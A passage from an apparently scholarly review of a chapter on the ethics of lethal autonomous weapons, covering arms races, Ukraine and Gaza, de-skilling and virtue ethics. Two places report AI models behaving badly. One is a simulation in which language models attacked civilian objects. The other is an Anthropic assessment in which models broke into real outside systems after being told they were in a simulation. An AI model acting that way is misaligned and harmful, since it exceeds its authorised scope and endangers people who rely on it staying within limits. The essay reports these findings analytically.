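The pessimists also expect an arms race in which the least scrupulous win. Scharre adds that countries that believe they are in a race will deploy unsafe systems and endanger themselves as much as their opponents. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that militaries pursuing superiority can lose control of their technology. A survey from January 2026 is consistent with these concerns. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the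 least support in every country. But people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military uses more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country needs to have. That kind of reasoning drives arms races, though the survey found only a correlation and measured the opinions of the public, not those of defence ministries.

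As evidence that restraint puts a country at a disadvantage, Reichberg and Syse mention that engineers at leading American technology firms were refusing to work on lethal projects, while their Chinese counterparts reportedly had fewer scruples. This is out of date. Employee protests in 2018 led Google to give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, notes that OpenAI and Meta have also removed their bans on military use, and lists Pentagon contracts from June and July 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some resistance remains. Jungherr and colleagues mention a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits the company wanted to place on military uses of its models.

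Refusing military work may never have made as much difference as either side supposed. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, points out that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons rely on very similar computer vision, so a company that works only on consumer products may still advance military technology.

An international agreement could slow an arms race, and a United Nations group of government experts had until November 2026 to agree on the elements of such an agreement. But the group works by consensus, and *Warfare* lists Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea among the states that were not early supporters of a ban.

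### Machines that misjudge, fail or change hands

Soldiers today often can't identify the enemy by uniform, because irregular fighters dress as civilians. The pessimists say that telling fighters from civilians takes subtle judgements of context that machines cannot make. One way round this is to use LAWS only in zones of heavy fighting, sometimes called "kill boxes", from which civilians have presumably fled. Lin and colleagues mention these zones as a possible training ground for early machines. That presumption about civilians is dangerous, because the people who stay behind in a bombarded town are often too old, ill or poor to leave.

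Lin and colleagues also ask why a machine should have to be perfect. They imagine a girl chasing a ball towards an armed robot in a building full of terrorists. The robot might shoot her, but so might a soldier full of adrenaline. They think a robot that is no worse than the soldier may be good enough for now. This is reasonable for one encounter, but a thousand robots running the same software will all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

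Unpredictability makes this worse. Reichberg and Syse attribute it to the size of the programs, which have millions of lines of code and so many programmers that none of them understands the whole. They fear errors "of epic proportions", including attacks on friendly troops. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier, smaller failure of this kind, in which a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007 and killed nine soldiers of its own army. Reichberg and Syse's explanation is now dated. Modern neural networks are hard to predict mainly because they follow rules produced by training rather than written by programmers, and engineers can only partly say what those rules are.

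Reichberg and Syse add that soldiers will not trust such machines and so will not use them, which would cancel the military benefit. This is in some tension with the fear of epic errors, because an unused weapon harms nobody, and the danger arises when soldiers trust a weapon more than they should.

Hackers might also take over a machine. An off switch would give its owners a safeguard, but Lin and colleagues point out that the enemy might find the switch too. They also mention that a rogue officer might override a weapon's restrictions. Armies have handled the same problem with nuclear weapons through strict procedures.

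The pessimists' last argument is that even if engineers can build a robot that obeys the laws of war, some governments will not want one, and thieves can reprogram a robot that does. This seems to me the hardest argument for the optimists to answer, because their predictions are about well-programmed machines used by people who mean well.

### What has happened in war since

The chapter had almost no battlefield evidence about LAWS to draw on. In March 2021, a month after it appeared, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish how many people, if any, such drones had killed without an operator selecting the target.

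The war in Ukraine has produced better data, mostly about drones that are only partly autonomous. A pilot typically chooses the target, and software flies the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones may take one or two. These figures support the optimists' claims about precision and cost, but they don't show whether fewer people die, because an army with the same number of drones can now hit several times as many targets.

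Precision has not protected civilians in Ukraine either. UN human rights monitors attributed 27% of the civilian deaths they recorded there in January 2025 to short-range drones, more than to any other weapon. Most such drones carry a camera, so the pilot can see who they are about to hit. Because people fly these drones, the figure isn't evidence against autonomous weapons, but it does count against the assumption that more accurate weapons do less harm to civilians.

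The important systems in Gaza have been decision-support systems. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 on Lavender, software that rated residents by how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held throughout, as many as 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Officers said they sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

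If the officers are right, the approval was close to a formality, and people trusted the machine too much. But commanders decided how many civilian deaths the army would accept, and stricter rules would have led to fewer deaths from the same list. So the case is better evidence of how many targets AI can supply, and what its owners choose to do with them, than of whether the machine identifies people better or worse than an analyst would.

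The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 raise the same difficulty. Jungherr and colleagues summarise reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. There were also reports of civilian casualties. To tell which side of the break-even point the campaign fell on, one would need the deaths per strike and a good estimate of how many strikes there would have been without the software.

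### Language models and the laws of war

Researchers can test software more directly by having it make decisions in a simulated war. Drinkall had three commercial language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, play national leaders in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Each crisis ran over several turns, and Drinkall recorded which targets the models chose and how much civilian harm they accepted.

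All three models attacked civilian objects, which violates the legal principle of distinction, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The average score for expected civilian casualties also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The study tested models that nobody had adapted for military use, and by late 2026 they are well behind the best. It also compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether human officers would have done better in the same game. The difference between the models is perhaps the most useful result. An army that picks one model over another may end up with several times as many attacks on civilians, and the usual tests of knowledge and coding would not reveal this beforehand.

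### How the technical assumptions have aged

Reichberg and Syse expected machine intelligence to remain "highly selective" for the foreseeable future, good at particular tasks and useless outside them. This was a common view in 2020, but it is now wrong. A single commercial model can write software, do research mathematics and draft a military plan. The weapons are often still narrow, since the software in a cheap drone may do little more than follow a vehicle across a screen. The broader abilities of newer models have mattered most for planning and target selection.

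Reichberg and Syse also wrote that machines were largely unable to tell anger from fear. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models standard tests of emotional intelligence, and the models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for people. But the tests used written scenes, which are much easier to interpret than a face seen through smoke. Faces are also a poor guide to emotion, for people and machines alike. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry. And knowing the emotion would not settle who is a fighter, since a civilian whose house soldiers are searching may well be furious and a conscript with a rifle may be terrified.

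Reichberg and Syse thought training a network towards good character was well in the future, but a form of it arrived within two years. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the results. This is close to the hybrid the chapter describes. It is unclear whether the method produces virtue, and trained habits do not always hold in unfamiliar conditions.

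*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The tests involved no weapons, but a LAWS that mistook a real street for part of an exercise could kill the people there.

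## What does the chapter conclude, and what has been made of it since?

Reichberg and Syse take no position on whether armies should have LAWS, because they think it is too uncertain whether such weapons would cause more suffering or less. They turn to the soldiers who will have to work with AI, and the chapter ends with questions about what that work will do to a soldier's character.

Those questions would remain even if a treaty banned LAWS, because analysts would still approve targets that software had picked. The force mix includes these analysts as well as infantry who work alongside robots. Reichberg and Syse say that ethicists had fallen behind the technology in this area, and wanted to fill the gap.

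### Virtues or rules?

Reichberg and Syse propose to study the force mix through virtue ethics, mainly because it is flexible. It focuses on the dispositions a person needs to do a job well, and these can change with a soldier's unit, battlefield and equipment. Armies already train people this way too, and many military cultures expect a good officer to acquire courage and prudence. They add that Asian traditions have similar ideas, which would help an international discussion.

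Virtue ethics is convenient because it is familiar, but that doesn't show it is right. Its flexibility is also a drawback, because telling an operator to be prudent gives her little help when the screen marks a van as hostile and she has thirty seconds to decide.

Reichberg and Syse consider a contrary view from a 2016 article by Marcus Schulzke. As they present it, machines cannot have virtues but can follow rules, so an army that relies more on machines should rely more on rules. They reply that AI makes virtue more important, because it puts the soldier's own role and competence under pressure. Soldiers may rely on AI systems instead of exercising their own virtues, and so lose those virtues, a process Reichberg and Syse call "de-skilling".

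This is a good reply to the argument as Reichberg and Syse state it, since a machine's need for rules is no evidence that its operator needs them too. But Schulzke's own argument is about the operators. He thinks unmanned weapons change what it means to display a virtue and transform the soldier's role, and he concludes that their operators need a more rule-based ethics. So he could accept everything Reichberg and Syse say about pressure on the soldier and still prefer rules.

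Rules do have advantages for operators at a console. An operator thousands of kilometres from the fighting has little use for physical courage, but a rule requiring him to check a second source before approving a strike makes clear exactly what he must do. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each name might have made fewer mistakes under such a rule. But an officer in a hurry can satisfy the rule by glancing at the second source, so armies probably need both rules and officers conscientious enough to check properly.

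Lang (2023), in *Regulating Weapons*, suggests how virtue and rules might fit together. He worries that virtue ethics can lead people to think a good commander need not be bound by rules, and he draws on Aristotle's view that people become good partly by growing up under good laws. Lang is mostly interested in who writes those laws. He would like international talks on LAWS to include drone operators and people from Pakistan and Yemen who have lived under drone strikes, because their experience gives them knowledge that diplomats lack. He admits this is unlikely to happen soon. His proposal is about treaties, so it doesn't settle how much of an operator's training should consist of rules.

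### The four closing questions

The chapter closes with four groups of questions for further research:

1. Which human qualities must continue to guide decisions in war, and how can armies prevent AI from weakening them?
2. Does the Stoic ideal of the calm soldier undervalue fear, anger, distrust, doubt and remorse, and how will AI change the way people understand and develop such emotions?
3. Can a system that uses language and learns be a trustworthy partner in dialogue, which the Socratic tradition considers necessary for virtue and good decisions?
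4. Which virtues matter most in the force mix, and will moderation, prudence and courage themselves change?

The third question has changed most since 2020. It was fairly speculative then, but an officer can now ask a commercial language model to criticise a plan and get a competent answer. Socratic dialogue also requires people to say what they believe and stand by it until someone shows them they are wrong. A language model may instead drop a sound objection because the user pushes back.

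Reichberg and Syse also ask whether the term "digital twin" captures the relationship. Engineers use it for a computer model that is useful because it mirrors a real object, such as a jet engine, and changes as the object does. The term seems a poor description of a system that recommends targets, since such a system is useful partly because it may notice something the officer has missed.

The questions are also hard to reconcile with the chapter's opening assumption that AI is a tool. Reichberg and Syse now write that a soldier's encounter with AI is "not only" that of a user with a tool, because the system can make "seemingly superior" and self-sufficient decisions. The word "seemingly" could preserve the assumption if AI is in fact a tool but soldiers experience it as something more. Part of their training would then be to remember that it is a tool.

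But this solves only half the problem. Reichberg and Syse describe an ordinary tool as an extension of its user's intentions. A weapon that selects a target nobody intended does not extend anyone's intentions in that sense, even if the soldier remembers that it is a machine, so it is still unclear who is responsible.

Reichberg and Syse say their questions apply to nursing and other professions, but they want to begin with the military, where AI research "arguably has come the furthest". That claim was doubtful in 2020, and by 2025 the Pentagon was buying AI from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public.

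### The editors' firmer position

In the volume's introduction, von Braun and colleagues, who include Reichberg, write that nobody should deploy unsupervised lethal autonomous weapons systems, given the present state of the technology and for the foreseeable future. They also call for international standards and insist that human beings remain accountable on every battlefield, including in cyberspace.

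The chapter and the introduction don't contradict each other, since the chapter surveys a debate and the introduction makes recommendations. Syse was not an editor, and the introduction draws partly on the concluding statement of the Vatican conference, so it may reflect what a large group could agree on. Still, the editors object that the technology isn't good enough, which is a pragmatic argument in the chapter's sense. An editor who fully accepted the objection from dignity or from practical wisdom would have no reason to mention the state of the technology.

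Reichberg and Syse's rule is also narrower than it may seem. It prohibits weapons with a human out of the loop, which would include Harpy once launched, but allows weapons with a human on the loop, even if that person has only a few seconds to use the veto.

The introduction comes closest to the chapter's last pages in its discussion of training. The editors want AI designed to improve soldiers' moral judgement, and they think soldiers will need both more training and a very different kind of training, which they don't describe.

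### Warring with Machines

Reichberg and Syse pursued their questions in PRIO's *Warring with Machines*, a project that Reichberg led from January 2020 to December 2023 with a grant from the Research Council of Norway. The project aimed to produce moral guidelines for using AI in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning. Its members included several people whose work the chapter uses, such as George Lucas, from whom it takes the term "force mix", and James Cook, who warned against romanticising risk. Another member was the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had already written about the moral de-skilling of soldiers.

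In 2023 Syse co-edited a collection that came out of the project. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Helkala, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) introduces it as a collection about the people who serve alongside AI. Judging by the summaries there, however, many of the papers return to the older debate about the weapons. Leonard Kahn asks whether the use of LAWS can respect human dignity and suggests criteria for judging this, while Dean asks how much weight to give to public revulsion. Taylor Smith proposes a form of collective responsibility for cases in which no individual seems to deserve the blame, an argument missing from the chapter, which assumes that AI is a tool. Moreno and colleagues do write about soldiers, but they discuss the ethics of experiments in enhancing them with AI.

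### Do soldiers lose their moral skills?

The paper in the collection that deals most directly with the chapter's first question is by Sigurd Hovd, a doctoral researcher on the project. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor's account of de-skilling, which he presents roughly like this:

1. People acquire moral skills by practising them in real situations.
2. Soldiers can acquire military virtues such as courage and discipline only in war, and neither a classroom nor a simulator will do.
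3. Automation takes soldiers away from war.
4. Therefore future soldiers will lack the practical wisdom to supervise automated weapons.

Hovd rejects the second step. If only war could teach people to judge conduct in war, civilians in a parliament would have no standard for overseeing their own army. Most soldiers would never acquire the virtues either, because they see too little combat to form a habit.

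Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968, when US soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers. Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Vallor regards him as a model of military virtue. Hovd points out that much of Thompson's character may have come from outside the military, from a family that valued integrity and denounced racism in Georgia, the Episcopal church, and the Boy Scouts. He thinks a person with that background could also supervise autonomous weapons well.

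The example is only partly convincing. Thompson's upbringing may explain why he acted once he knew about the massacre, but he knew about it because he was flying over the village. A supervisor with the same upbringing, watching coloured markers on a map, might never learn that there was a massacre to stop. So even if Hovd is right that people keep their character when they are far from the battlefield, distance may still make them worse supervisors, as Vallor argues.

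Hovd thinks the greater danger lies in institutions. A skill depends on its surroundings, so a person can become less capable without changing. A champion cross-country skier from the 1970s would do badly at a modern world championship because new skis and waxes favour more muscular athletes. Similarly, AI may change what an army can do so much that its leaders' moral habits no longer fit.

Hovd's example is American drone strikes. Drones reduced the money, personnel and political risk that air power required, and the United States used it more. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that drones as such did not violate the laws of war. Hovd objects that judging the technology "as such" ignores scale. Even if one strike is proportionate, years of armed drones overhead may terrorise a whole population, and no single operator can see that wider effect. He therefore expects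 de-skilling among military leaders more than among operators.

This is a good account of how decisions that are each defensible can add up to something indefensible. It is less clear that "de-skilling" is the right word. The skier still has every skill he had, and generals who misjudge a large drone campaign may never have known how to judge one. The distinction affects the remedy, because operators who are losing an ability need practice, but more practice for them won't help if nobody is looking at the campaign as a whole.

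Hovd also disagrees with the chapter about what would count as a loss. Reichberg and Syse worry about soldiers handing their virtues over to machines. Hovd considers it largely unproblematic if ethical knowledge moves from professionals' heads into technology and institutional rules, provided the institution as a whole keeps it. If officers stopped checking for hospitals because targeting software excluded them automatically, the army would have lost nothing, on Hovd's view. But if a hospital moved and nobody updated the database, an officer who still had the habit of checking might notice.

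### From killer robots to decision support

Syse took up the questions about emotion and virtue with Martin Cook of the US Naval War College, another member of the project. In *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, Syse and Cook (2023) call prudence a key virtue for an army that uses AI, and good storytelling a virtue that goes with it. They also argue that fear can help people understand what is at stake, whereas Arkin lists a robot's lack of fear as an advantage.

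Storytelling, a surprising addition, is clearly useful for training. After a bad strike, the software can supply a sensor log and a confidence score, but someone still has to explain to the next class of recruits what happened and what the crew should have noticed.

The biggest change since 2021 is greater attention to decision-support systems. In the talk *AI Applications in the Military Domain; Ethical Opportunities and Risks*, Reichberg observed that systems meant to assist human decisions had received far less attention than those meant to replace them. The 2021 chapter has the same imbalance. *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* (Reichberg and Syse, 2024) treats the two kinds of system separately and discusses five problems with software that recommends targets.

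Reichberg and Syse discuss overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples and then fails on new ones, as well as classification errors and information overload. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over other evidence, and automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking it. These last two are the most relevant to the chapter's first question, because an officer who has stopped checking is no longer practising that skill, though he may still have it.

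The 2024 work is also more practical. Reichberg and Syse recommend testing a system rigorously early in its design, then changing it based on what users report during training. They also apply virtue ethics to designers as well as soldiers. That is an improvement, because a prudent operator can do little about a screen that leaves out what she needs to know.

Reichberg's other work has moved in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (Cole, Howard and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, follows AI from intelligence gathering through command to the use of weapons. It argues that ethical use brings military advantage, for example by making alliances easier. That may persuade a defence minister, but it would give him no reason to behave well when misconduct would bring more advantage. In a short article, *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial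 Intelligence* (2024), Reichberg wrote that machine learning had considerably raised the stakes. According to PRIO, one theme of a panel he moderated was that armies' growing reliance on AI tools is itself creating pressure for more autonomous weapons. If so, decision support and LAWS are less separate than the 2021 chapter made them look.

### Can good judgement make an opaque system usable?

The pessimists in the chapter think soldiers will not trust a machine whose workings nobody can understand. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, answer that a commander with good character, trained judgement and some technical knowledge can use such a machine responsibly. She learns what the system does well and how to tell when it is near its limits, much as a skilled handler gets to know a dog.

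A point in their own article weakens the comparison. They mention that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. A commander's knowledge of her software could therefore be out of date after the next update, while a handler's knowledge of her dog stays useful for years.

By default, Wood and Rebera would not use an opaque system. Their exception depends on treating judgement as a limited resource, which people use up by making decisions and recover by resting. In their example, a commander is watching an enemy mobilise. She can cope for now, but a second front or sabotage behind her lines would leave her unable to judge everything properly, and neither colleagues nor more predictable software can take over enough of the work. She may then give an opaque system a limited task, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles,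 and keep her judgement for the rest.

This usefully corrects the idea that more human control is always better, since an exhausted officer who approves everything isn't exercising much control. But the commander has to estimate how much judgement she has left, and tired people are often bad at that. Wood and Rebera reply that superiors should take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it, which works only if the superior is less tired and has time to notice the problem.

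Reichberg and Syse also think their default of delegating only when necessary reduces the risk of de-skilling, because people will keep practising. They imagine a meter that runs from 100 (full capacity for judgement) to 0. Anyone who has delegated a task should finish the day close to 0. If they don't, they have delegated too much. This test fits badly with their own example of a commander who delegates because she expects a second front. If the enemy never opens one, she will finish with capacity to spare and fail the test, although her precaution may have been reasonable. An officer who finishes at 0 would also have no capacity left to make decisions during a night attack.

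Wood and Rebera also concede that people will lose a skill if they always hand that task to the machine first, and Wood and Rebera know of no sure way to prevent this. They hope that reflection will help soldiers notice the loss of their own abilities, and that humanistic skills such as judgement will grow as technical ones decline. But the task that frees the most judgement when handed over is likely to be one that needed a lot of it, so handing it over every time could weaken the judgement they want to protect.

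### What would show de-skilling?

Neither Hovd nor Wood and Rebera measured soldiers' judgement, so in their work de-skilling is a plausible risk, not a finding. A test for soldiers could follow Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared doctors' unaided performance before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

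An army could run a similar test by giving officers difficult targeting cases without software, letting half of them work with a decision-support system for a year, and then testing everyone again without it. Hurried approvals during a war would not be enough to show a loss of skill, because an officer who spends twenty seconds on a name may be able to judge the case well but have orders to be quick.

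Scoring would be much harder than in medicine, because experienced officers may disagree about whether someone was right to hold fire, whereas a laboratory can confirm an adenoma. A written test might also measure the wrong thing. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* distinguishes simulated virtue, which produces answers that look ethically correct, from internalised virtue, which guides judgement under pressure. A cadet who has trained with AI could become very good at simulating virtue. The test would therefore need realistic exercises, with cases in which the approved answer is wrong.

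Even a good test of this kind would not settle the dispute between Vallor and Hovd. If Vallor is right, supervisors who have never been to war will do worse than veterans, and an army could check that by comparing the two groups. On Hovd's view, individual scores may stay the same while the institution goes wrong. To test that, researchers would have to find out whether anyone at headquarters or in parliament reconsidered the total harm when a new system doubled the number of strikes.

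### Who cites the chapter?

Citations of the chapter are hard to find. The editors' introduction, which Reichberg co-wrote, summarises it along with the other chapters. The clearest use by someone else is in Leonard Kahn's paper on dignity, which quotes the sentence about the conveyor belt as a statement of the view he opposes, though that paper appeared in the collection that Syse co-edited.

Some of the works closest to the chapter's subject do not cite it. Hovd instead cites Reichberg's book on Aquinas for the idea that a soldier's obedience should never be blind. Wood and Rebera cite Schulzke's article but not the chapter, in which Reichberg and Syse tried to answer it.
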